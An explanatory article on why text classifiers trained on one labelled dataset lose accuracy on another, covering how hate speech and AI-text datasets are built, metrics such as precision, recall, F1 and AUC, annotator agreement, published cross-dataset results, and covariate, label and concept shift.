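# Why text classifiers trained on one labelled dataset fail on another: dataset shift, precision and recall, and annotation quality

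## How is a text classifier trained and scored?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into predefined categories, such as spam or not spam, hate speech or not, and written by a person or generated by a machine. Most classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of texts by hand, a training procedure fits a statistical model to those labels, and the developers score the model on labelled texts that were not used in training. Online platforms use classifiers to choose posts for removal or human review, and social scientists use them to count things in collections too large to read.

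Published scores for text classifiers are often high, but they often fall, sometimes far, when someone runs the same classifier on a dataset that a different team labelled for what seems to be the same thing. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from hate speech and abuse detection, a field with well over a hundred datasets and no agreed definition of what they contain. To understand why the scores fall, it helps to know how these datasets are made and what each score measures.

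### Making a labelled dataset

A team starts by choosing a platform to collect text from. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Twitter (now X) was a source for 70 of them, and Facebook, the next most common social network, was a source for 15.

Then the team has to decide which posts the annotators will read. A random sample represents the platform accurately, but annotators spend most of their time on posts that aren't hateful. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful, so 10,000 random tweets would yield under 300 examples of the positive class, the category that the classifier should find. Many teams therefore search for slurs and other keywords, a method used for 73 of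 the 135 surveyed datasets. This raises the prevalence, the share of texts in the dataset with a positive label. It also brings in harmless posts that contain a listed word and leaves out hateful posts that contain none of them.

A dataset that researchers still use after nine years shows the whole sequence. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues built it for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). They searched Twitter for terms listed on Hatebase, a website where internet users record words they regard as hate speech. They then collected the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets) and randomly sampled 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term.

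Annotators also need annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as positive. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend testing the guidelines on a small pilot batch and revising them before the main work. Guidelines for complex projects can run to many pages, while those for crowd workers, who label texts online for small payments, often fit on one screen. Davidson and colleagues gave their crowd workers a definition of hate speech, a paragraph of explanation, and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. The workers chose among three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither.

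Other teams often cannot find out what definitions or instructions a dataset's annotators were given. Wang and colleagues found no definition of hate speech for 23 of their 135 datasets. Such information is missing more often across language research in general. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. They found released guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and a report of annotator training for 18.7%.

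Because people disagree, most teams collect several labels for each text and merge them, most often by majority vote. In the Davidson data, at least three workers labelled each tweet, and only the 24,802 tweets with a majority label were kept. About 5% of these were labelled hate speech, but only 1.3% unanimously. The finished dataset gives a tweet the same label whether the vote was two to one or three to nothing.

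Many classifiers need two categories where the annotators used three, and researchers who convert the categories differently can end up with very different data from the same tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of tests for hate speech detectors, merged "offensive" with "neither" in the Davidson data, so that 5.8% of the tweets were hateful. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) added to the hateful tweets those that the majority had called offensive and at least one worker had called hate speech, and they discarded the other offensive tweets. In their test data, 52.6% of the tweets are hateful.

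Finally, the team splits the texts, usually at random, into a training part and a test part, often with a third part for choosing settings or for other experiments. Shubeli and colleagues used 50% of the Davidson tweets for training and 20% for testing. Scoring a classifier on held-out texts from the same dataset as its training texts is called an in-dataset test.

### From a text to a decision

A classifier first turns a text into a number. Davidson and colleagues represented each tweet as a long list of features: weighted counts of its words, word pairs and word triples, and some measures of grammar, readability and sentiment. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds everything up, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

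p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training finds the weights and the constant b that bring p close to 1 for the positive texts in the training part and close to 0 for the negative ones. Any feature that helps can receive a large weight, even if it has little to do with hatred.

Shubeli and colleagues trained a newer kind of classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT computes its own features from the text, and training adjusts these features along with the final weights. The researchers also tried a method that requires no training on the dataset. They asked LLaMA-3, a larger language model from Meta, whether a text was hateful and told it to answer 0 or 1. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to those two answers, averaging over ten wordings of the question.

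In each case, the classifier outputs a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Developers commonly set the threshold at 0.5, but a platform that wants to avoid wrongful removals may prefer 0.9.

### Scoring the decisions

In this example, the test set has 1,000 texts, of which the annotators labelled 100 positive and 900 negative, so the prevalence is 10%. The classifier produces only four different scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

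| Score | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 135 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 720 |

With the threshold at 0.5 the classifier flags the texts in the first two rows. A confusion matrix sets these decisions against the labels:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

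Precision is the share of flagged texts that are labelled positive (80 of 125, or 0.64). Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positive texts that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of negative texts that it flags (45 of 900, or 0.05). Of the three, only precision combines counts from both the positive and negative texts, so it depends on the prevalence of positive texts.

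F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, which stays nearer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71

F1 can also be calculated for the negative class by treating "not flagged" as the prediction of interest. Precision is then 855/875, recall is 855/900, and F1 is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.84. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that some papers use the same name for a different calculation, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes their harmonic mean. The two methods give 0.837 and 0.840 in this example, but their results can differ by as much as 0.5.

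Researchers use macro-F1 because accuracy, the share of correct decisions, overstates a classifier's performance when positives are rare. The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 0.935, but a program that never flagged anything would score 0.90, with a macro-F1 of 0.47. Even so, an average over classes can hide a weak result on the class that matters most. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90, but their classifier's precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. They also describe fitting the final model to the entire dataset before predicting a label for each tweet in it, so these figures may be higher than a proper in-dataset test would have given.

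All these metrics except prevalence change when the threshold moves:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so AUC doesn't require choosing one. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a positive and a negative text. The positive text has the higher score in 81,000 of them and ties in 7,155, so the AUC is (81,000 + 3,577.5) / 90,000, or 0.94. Random scores would give 0.5. Shubeli and colleagues chose AUC for their experiments because it remains comparable between datasets with different prevalence. However,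 AUC measures only the ranking, so a classifier can rank the texts of a new dataset well and still mislabel many of them if the old threshold doesn't suit the new scores.

### Agreement between annotators

All these metrics are calculated as if the labels were correct. As evidence that the labels are reliable, some dataset makers report how much their annotators agreed. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, cites a finding that only about two thirds of datasets include an agreement figure.

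The raw percentage of matching labels misleads for the same reason that accuracy does. Suppose that two annotators each label 100 of 1,000 texts positive, and that they have 70 of those in common. They agree on 940 texts, or 94%. But two people who each picked 100 texts at random would be expected to agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

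κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Here alpha is also 0.67. Klie and colleagues explain that alpha can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, whereas Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who have both labelled every item.

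A single agreement figure can hide a lot of disagreement between annotators. For the Davidson data, the crowdsourcing company reported a score of 92%, but only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority called hate speech had a unanimous vote.

High agreement means that annotators apply the guidelines in the same way. Klie and colleagues stress that it cannot establish whether the guidelines capture the phenomenon the dataset is supposed to represent. It also does not show that another team would assign the same labels. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explain the Flag*. They had three people relabel each of 1,600 tweets from existing English, French and Greek datasets, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers pejorative or discriminatory language about a person or group based on identity. The annotators all belonged to or worked with organisations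 concerned with online safety and digital rights.

| | Alpha among the new annotators | New majority labels that match the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.54 | 66% |
| French | 0.74 | 57% |
| Greek | 0.65 | 72% |

The French annotators agreed with one another best and with the original labels least. A classifier that reproduced the original French labels perfectly would be 57% accurate on the new ones, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Liartis and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the new and original labels largely to different definitions, most clearly for Greek, where the original dataset covered offensive language in general. They allow that some original labels may be errors. The match would probably be better on an ordinary stream of mostly harmless posts, because they chose the tweets to give a rough balance of hateful and harmless ones.

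### What an in-dataset test assumes

Trusting a score on held-out texts means assuming that the training and test texts are independent draws from one distribution, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains. Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting text x with label y. If both sets come from the same P, any correlation between wording and label in the training texts will appear at about the same strength in the test texts, and the test score will be a fair estimate of performance on further texts from P. Splitting a dataset at random makes the assumption roughly true of its two parts.

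The split cannot guarantee that the classifier's future texts will also come from P. They would have to come from the same platform and period, through the same keyword search, and the people who judge them would have to follow the same guidelines and voting rule. A moderator on another site does not have texts that meet these conditions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a test result carries over only where something connects the test setting with the setting of use, and that a change in the inputs or in their relation to the outcomes can break that connection.

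A larger test part reduces chance error, but the score is still an estimate for the same P. In the worked example, the recall of 0.80 is based on 100 positive texts, so its standard error is 0.04. With 10,000 positive texts, the standard error would be 0.004. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists sufficient size as one of the standard conditions for a score to generalise, along with identical distribution and a model that is independent of the test data.

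In a cross-dataset test, a researcher trains a classifier on one labelled dataset, the source, and scores it on another, the target, without further training. *xList-Hate* (2026) defines its cross-dataset experiments this way. The results often appear as a grid. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), for example, each row is a training dataset, each column is a test dataset, and each cell gives a macro-F1 score, with the in-dataset tests marked. Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target in the joint distribution of texts and labels. The target dataset has its own platform, sampling method and annotators, so a low score can mean that the classifier misclassified unfamiliar texts, or that it labelled them as the source annotators would have but the target annotators judged them differently.

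## How much do classifiers lose on a dataset they were not trained on?

By 2018, research groups had published many hate speech detectors that scored well on their own datasets, but few people had run one group's detector on another group's data. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven of these detectors and applied the six two-class ones to four datasets. One dataset holds 115,864 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. The other three come from Twitter: the Davidson tweets, with "offensive" and "neither" merged into one non-hateful class; about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither by Waseem and colleagues; and 2,435 tweets labelled for hatred of refugees and Muslims.

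The table gives macro-F1, with the in-dataset tests in bold. CNN+GRU, LSTM and the multilayer perceptron are types of neural network.

| Classifier and source | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | **0.86** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CNN+GRU, Davidson | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
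| CNN+GRU, Waseem | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |
| LSTM, Waseem | 0.23 | 0.33 | **0.78** | 0.47 |

Every classifier lost at least 19 points (hundredths of F1) when tested on a dataset it was not trained on, and the largest loss was 69. Twelve of the 18 cross-dataset scores are no higher than a program would get by never flagging anything. Going by the class sizes, that program would get a macro-F1 of 0.47 on the Wikipedia comments, 0.49 on the Davidson tweets, 0.41 on the Waseem tweets and 0.45 on the tweets about refugees and Muslims. A classifier with a score as low as 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments must have flagged more than four fifths of the harmless ones.

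When Gröndahl and colleagues retrained four types of model on each dataset and tested them on that same dataset, the best and worst scores were never more than 7 points apart. They concluded that the type of data and the labelling criteria matter more than the model's architecture.

They also tried five of the classifiers on the Davidson tweets that annotators had called offensive but not hateful. Four classifiers called 60% to 77% of these tweets hateful. The fifth, trained on the tweets about refugees and Muslims, called 89% of them non-hateful. That score is misleading, because on average over 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from the classifier's small vocabulary, and it had learned to treat an unknown word as a sign that a tweet was harmless.

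### Measuring the loss from both ends

BERT soon replaced these models. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained it on four datasets of English tweets and filled in the same kind of grid. Two were Waseem's and Davidson's. The third, by Founta and colleagues, has almost 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The fourth is OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, with 14,100 tweets. The researchers reduced every labelling scheme to abusive or not abusive, and this time they counted Davidson's "offensive" tweets as abusive.

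| Source | Prevalence | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 26% | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 77% | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

The size of the loss depends on which score the cross-dataset score is compared with. The classifier trained on OLID scores 0.77 on OLID but 0.92 on Founta, because Founta is an easier dataset for BERT. A classifier trained on Founta itself scores 0.93 there. Comparing the cross-dataset score with the source's in-dataset score shows how misleading the published figure was. Comparing it with the score of a classifier trained on the target shows how much performance is lost without labelled data from the target, and allows for the target's difficulty.

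Classifiers trained on another dataset score 2 to 41 points lower than the classifier trained on the target dataset. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review by Yin and Zubiaga, gives the range in this study as 2 to 30 points, but the grid contains two larger losses, both from the classifier trained on Waseem. BERT seems to have lost less than the older networks, as the review also notes, but part of the difference comes from the labels. A Waseem-trained classifier that flags an offensive tweet in the Davidson data is wrong under the 2018 conversion of the labels and right under the 2019 one.

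All four datasets consist of English tweets, but classifiers trained on one did not always work well on the others. The OLID classifier came within 2 points of Founta's own classifier on the Founta tweets, and the Founta classifier came within 3 points of OLID's on the OLID tweets. The Waseem classifier lost at least 18 points on every other dataset. The Waseem dataset is distributed as a list of tweet IDs, and by 2019 so many tweets had been lost that only 17 of the 1,972 racist ones remained, along with 2,910 sexist ones. A classifier trained on the remaining tweets learned to detect sexism, while the other datasets are labelled for abuse in general.

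The losses also depended on the direction of transfer. The Davidson classifier came within 2 points of Founta's own classifier on the Founta tweets, but the Founta classifier fell 18 points short of Davidson's own on the Davidson tweets. Calling two datasets compatible therefore makes little sense without saying which one was used for training and which for testing.

### Which labels and datasets transfer best

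*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* compared twelve sets of cross-dataset experiments published up to 2021. In all of them, performance dropped on new datasets, whatever the model. BERT and related models usually did best, but on some pairs of datasets a support vector machine (an older statistical method) or a simple word-based model did better.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) tested four model types across many abuse datasets and found that classifiers for broad categories, such as "toxicity", "offensive" and "abusive", transferred better than classifiers for hate speech. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko had found the same a year earlier. One reason is that broad categories often have characteristic vocabulary, such as swear words, that recurs across datasets. The review also cites disagreement over what hate speech is. Fortuna, Soler and Wanner (2020) compared the average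 word content of the classes in different datasets and found that Davidson's "hate speech" was far from Waseem's "racism" and "sexism" but fairly close to the "identity hate" in a set of Wikipedia comments published on Kaggle.

Classifiers sometimes transfer well between datasets from different platforms. The review reports an experiment by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) that included the Kaggle comments, the Founta tweets and a collection partly drawn from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Classifiers trained on any one of these three datasets scored above 70 on the other two. When the training or test dataset was not one of the three, scores were around 60 or lower. Together with the poor transfer between some Twitter datasets, this suggests that a shared platform is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer.

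Researchers disagree more about what makes a dataset a good source. Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of positive texts generalise better, at least to dissimilar targets, and the review lists two other studies that support this. In Wiegand and colleagues' experiment, however, the two datasets with the fewest abusive posts were the best sources, and Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm any effect of class proportions. The four Twitter datasets provide little evidence because only Davidson has a high prevalence. The classifiers trained on Davidson and on OLID, which has a prevalence of 33%, each averaged 0.76 on the other three datasets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko suggest that the studies conflict because the share of positives in the training data shifts a classifier's errors between the two classes, and an overall F1 does not always show this.

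Studies also disagree about how much the amount of training data matters. Karan and Šnajder (2018) found it to be one of the two biggest influences on cross-dataset performance. According to the review, it mattered little in the experiments that controlled other factors most carefully. The Twitter grid results fit the second finding, since Founta has seven times as many tweets as OLID, but training on it gave slightly worse results on Waseem.

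Studies agree more about how the method of collecting texts affects transfer. Wiegand and colleagues argued that datasets with less biased sampling are better to train on, and Razo and Kübler later reproduced the result. Pamungkas and Patti similarly favoured datasets that cover a wider range of abuse. Sampling may also explain why datasets with a low share of abusive posts transferred well in Wiegand's experiment, because teams that rely less on searching for slurs collect fewer but more varied abusive posts. But according to the review, few studies hold the datasets fixed while varying the model, and different studies rarely use the same datasets, so none of these rankings is firm.

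### Recent results on hate speech and mental health

Newer work on hate speech still finds that classifiers do worse on new data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) trained six neural classifiers on about 75,000 Bangla posts from existing datasets and tested them on about 200 newly collected and labelled posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The F1 of BanglaBERT, a version of BERT for Bangla, fell from 91.4 to 75.3 on the new posts, and to 63.4 on hate expressed indirectly through sarcasm or emojis. The accuracy of a simpler network fell from 78.0% to 51.2%. With so few new posts, chance could move these figures by several points, but it is very unlikely to explain BanglaBERT's 16-point drop.

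*PersonaHate* (2026) trains classifiers on synthetic posts generated from descriptions of imaginary people, to avoid the peculiarities of existing datasets. The best classifiers exceed an F1 of 70% on three of four benchmarks with different labelling schemes, which is respectable for classifiers trained on none of them but still modest. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) measures the loss between OLID and MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Shubeli and colleagues study how far a small budget for new labels can reduce such losses.

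A change of language usually adds to the loss, and how much it adds depends on the languages. Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020), as described in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, used English test texts that people had translated into several languages, so nearly everything but the language stayed the same. The loss from English to German was less than a third of the loss from English to Turkish. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) extends the comparison to 14 languages and still describes the causes of good and bad transfer between languages as underexplored.

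Hate speech may be a special case because people define it so differently, so mental-health research offers a comparison. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) trained BERT-type classifiers on a collection of posts from Kaggle to sort texts into four classes that stand in for clinical categories. It trained each classifier five times from different random starting points, so a single lucky or unlucky run cannot explain the results.

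| | AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| In-dataset | 0.983–0.987 | 0.862–0.883 |
| Reddit | 0.637–0.685 | 0.303–0.332 |
| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | |

With four equally common classes, random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.25 and an AUC of 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain its fall on Twitter. The classifiers had lost most of their ability to rank the posts. However, the labels are only proxies for a diagnosis, so the classes may well mean something different on each platform.

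### Detectors of AI-generated text

Detectors of AI-generated text also perform much worse on datasets they were not trained on, even though their labels do not depend on anyone's opinion. Either a person or a machine wrote the text, and whoever built the dataset usually knows which.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when classifiers were trained on one of two datasets and tested on the other. Both datasets come from research competitions held in 2025. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, and many of its human-written texts come from old novels. COLING is far larger and draws on Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific papers, student essays and other sources. The researchers trained four standard types of classifier on 30 measurements of each text, such as sentence complexity and the number of paragraphs. The scores are F1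 for the AI-written class, from 0 to 100.

| Classifier | PAN CLEF to PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, lost almost 30 points when trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING, but nothing when trained on COLING and tested on PAN CLEF. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. COLING may be better training data because it is more varied, or it may be a harder dataset, so that classifiers trained on it start from a lower score.

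The second explanation accounts for more of the asymmetry than they allow. The asymmetry reverses when each classifier is compared with one trained on the target dataset. On PAN CLEF, the classifiers trained on COLING are 13 to 19 points behind those trained on PAN CLEF. On COLING, the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF are at most 11 points behind those trained on COLING, and logistic regression is a point ahead.

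The scores near 78 are also close to what a program would get by calling every text AI-written. About 64% of the texts in PAN CLEF's validation set are AI-written, so such a program would have a precision of 0.64, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 78. Its F1 on the COLING test texts would be about 77. Three of the four classifiers trained on COLING score within 2 points of the program on PAN CLEF, and all four trained on PAN CLEF score below it on COLING. The random forest trained on COLING wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human-written texts (74%) even on its own dataset, so it had little performance to lose on another.

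Part of the loss on COLING may come from the researchers' software rather than from any difference in the writing. The most influential measurement for the PAN CLEF classifier was the diversity of word classes (nouns, verbs and so on), defined as the entropy of their distribution. It averages about 2.3 in PAN CLEF's human texts and 12.0 in COLING's. Entropy cannot exceed about 6 with the few dozen word classes that tagging software distinguishes, so the researchers may have calculated this measurement differently for the two datasets.

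*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, directly on the texts. The four benchmarks are IntelLabs (academic peer reviews), MAGE (texts from ten domains and 27 language models), FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (texts from five domains and 17 language models). Each cell below gives the AUC, followed by recall at a 1% false positive rate. Recall at such a low rate is the more practical figure if a false positive means accusing a student of cheating.

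| Source | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | **1.000 / 99.9%** | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | **0.982 / 80.1%** | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | **0.997 / 92.4%** | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | **0.976 / 78.4%** |

The asymmetry appears whichever way the loss is measured. The MIRAGE detector ranks peer reviews almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, while the detector trained on peer reviews has an AUC of only 0.752 on MIRAGE. On MAGE, all three detectors trained on other datasets did worse than a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 output, which reached 0.725 without further training. A detector with a high AUC can still be of little practical use. On FAID, the MIRAGE detector has an AUC of 0.920 but finds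 only 4% of the machine-written texts when it is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written ones.

MAGE detectors did very well on a fifth dataset, HC3, which contains answers from humans and from an early version of ChatGPT. Across its five domains, their average AUC was 0.988 and their average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 89.6%. Both figures are higher than on MAGE itself, perhaps because early ChatGPT's answers are easy to recognise.

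Shen and colleagues ran a milder test within MAGE to find out what goes wrong. They trained a detector on nine of the ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain, so that only the kind of text changed and the language models stayed the same. The average AUC was still 0.934. But 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts (60.4%) received a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would not have corrected these errors.

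Both figures can be true because the detector gave most machine-written texts even higher scores, so it still ranked the texts fairly well, although its probabilities had become unreliable. A user could not have spotted the errors from the scores, because the detector gave 99.4% of all texts, human and machine-written, a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and 31% of these confident decisions were wrong.

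*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with formal essays by native English writers. One public detector flagged 56% of them at a setting meant to give false alarms on 1% of human texts.

### In-dataset scores as a guide to cross-dataset scores

The classifier with the best score on its own dataset can do worse than others on new data. In the 2018 grid, the CNN+GRU beat the LSTM on the Waseem tweets by 0.83 to 0.78 but did worse than the LSTM on all three other datasets. The CNN+GRU had previously set records on six datasets, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. Another record-setting classifier, which combined an LSTM with decision trees, had an inflated score because its developers had extracted features from the training and test texts together. It lost around 30 points on a different dataset.

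The four detectors of Shen and colleagues rank in the opposite order on other datasets from the order on their own. In-dataset, IntelLabs has the highest AUC, followed by FAID, MAGE and MIRAGE. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, MIRAGE leads with 0.84, followed by MAGE (0.81), FAID (0.78) and IntelLabs (0.69). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the MAGE and MIRAGE detectors use a larger version of RoBERTa, and because peer reviews, which are easy to classify, count towards every average except the IntelLabs detector's. Still, the IntelLabs detector reached a perfect AUC on a single kind of document, and it may have needed to learn very little about machine writing to do so. The MIRAGE detector had only 1,000 training texts, the fewest of the three detectors whose training set sizes are published, which is further evidence against training set size as the main influence on transfer.

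Fortuna and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on abuse and came to a different conclusion. They found that in-dataset performance was among the most important factors in how well a classifier generalised, along with the choice of model and the type of abuse. The results are compatible if the in-dataset score mainly separates bad classifiers from decent ones. A classifier that cannot find abuse in its own dataset has learned nothing that could be useful in another. Among classifiers that all do well, small differences in score may come from patterns that exist only in the source dataset.

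In the PAN CLEF experiment, logistic regression had the lowest in-dataset score of the four classifiers on both datasets. But it scored highest when trained on COLING and tested on PAN CLEF, and was a close second when trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING. The support vector machine and XGBoost were 0.4 points apart on PAN CLEF, and Pudasaini and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them in repeated in-dataset tests. On COLING, the two classifiers were more than 9 points apart.

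## In what ways can two labelled datasets differ?

There are two ways to split the joint distribution of texts and labels into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y∣x) = P(y) P(x∣y)

The joint probability of a text x and a label y can be written as P(x)P(y∣x) or as P(y)P(x∣y). P(x) is how often each text occurs, and P(y∣x) is the probability that text x has the label y. P(y) is how common each label is, which for the positive class is called the prevalence, and P(x∣y) is how often each text occurs among those with label y. Both forms hold for any dataset, but the choice between them matters when two datasets differ, because a researcher can then ask which factor changed and which stayed the same.

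### Covariate, label and concept shift

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), introduced the term "dataset shift". In the opening chapter of the book, Amos Storkey distinguished several cases, including covariate shift and "prior probability shift", which most researchers now call label shift. The terms did not settle at once. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found six other names in use for dataset shift, along with definitions of covariate shift that contradicted one another. They proposed these definitions:

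| | Same in source and target | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(y∣x) | P(x) |
| Label shift | P(x∣y) | P(y) |
| Concept shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) |

(Their closing summary gives a different condition for prior probability shift, with P(y∣x) held fixed. It conflicts with their own numbered definition and looks like a slip.)

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the definitions to cause and effect. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the features determine the label, and label shift for problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Text classification includes both. Labelling hate speech is the first kind, because an annotator reads a post and then decides whether it is hateful. Detecting machine-written essays is the second kind, because an essay's origin affects its wording. For the second kind, they add another version of concept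 shift, in which P(x∣y) changes and P(y) does not. A new language model with a different style would be an example, even though "machine-written" still means the same thing.

Covariate shift would occur if one team labelled posts from a football forum and then posts from a gaming forum, with the same annotators and guidelines. Any given post would get the same label in either place, but the forums contain different posts. Label shift would occur if the share of machine-written essays at a university rose from 5% to 30%, while the students' own essays and the machine's essays each stayed as they were. The two conversions of the Davidson labels, one counting "offensive" as non-hateful and the other as abusive, are a real case of concept shift. The tweets are essentially the same, but the prevalence is about 6% under the first conversion and more than three quarters under the second.

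### What stays fixed under each shift

A simple classifier can show how each shift affects the scores. It flags every text that contains a slur from a list and no others. In the source dataset, 200 of 1,000 texts contain a listed slur. The annotators labelled 80 of these positive, along with 20 of the other 800. Each of the three remaining rows changes one factor, which raises the prevalence from 10% to 25%.

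| | Slur: positive / negative | No slur: positive / negative | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80 / 120 | 20 / 780 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Covariate shift | 240 / 360 | 10 / 390 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Label shift | 200 / 100 | 50 / 650 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Concept shift | 150 / 50 | 100 / 700 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Under covariate shift, slurs have become more common, but a text with a slur still has a 40% chance of being positive, and a text without one still has a 2.5% chance. Precision stays at 0.40 only because this classifier treats all flagged texts alike. An ordinary classifier flags many kinds of text, some more likely to be positive than others, so its precision changes with the mix. Only the right probability for each individual text is certain to stay the same. As Storkey points out, a model that has learned P(y∣x) correctly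 still gives the right probabilities under covariate shift. Real classifiers learn an approximation, which is usually best for the kinds of text that were common in the source dataset and can be very poor for texts that were rare or absent there.

Under label shift, recall and the false positive rate stay fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a short proof. A classifier sees only the text, so the label can affect its output only through the text. If the positive texts in the target have the same distribution as those in the source, the classifier will flag the same share of them, and the same goes for the negative texts. This is true of any classifier, as long as nobody retrains it or moves the threshold. AUC stays fixed too, because the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

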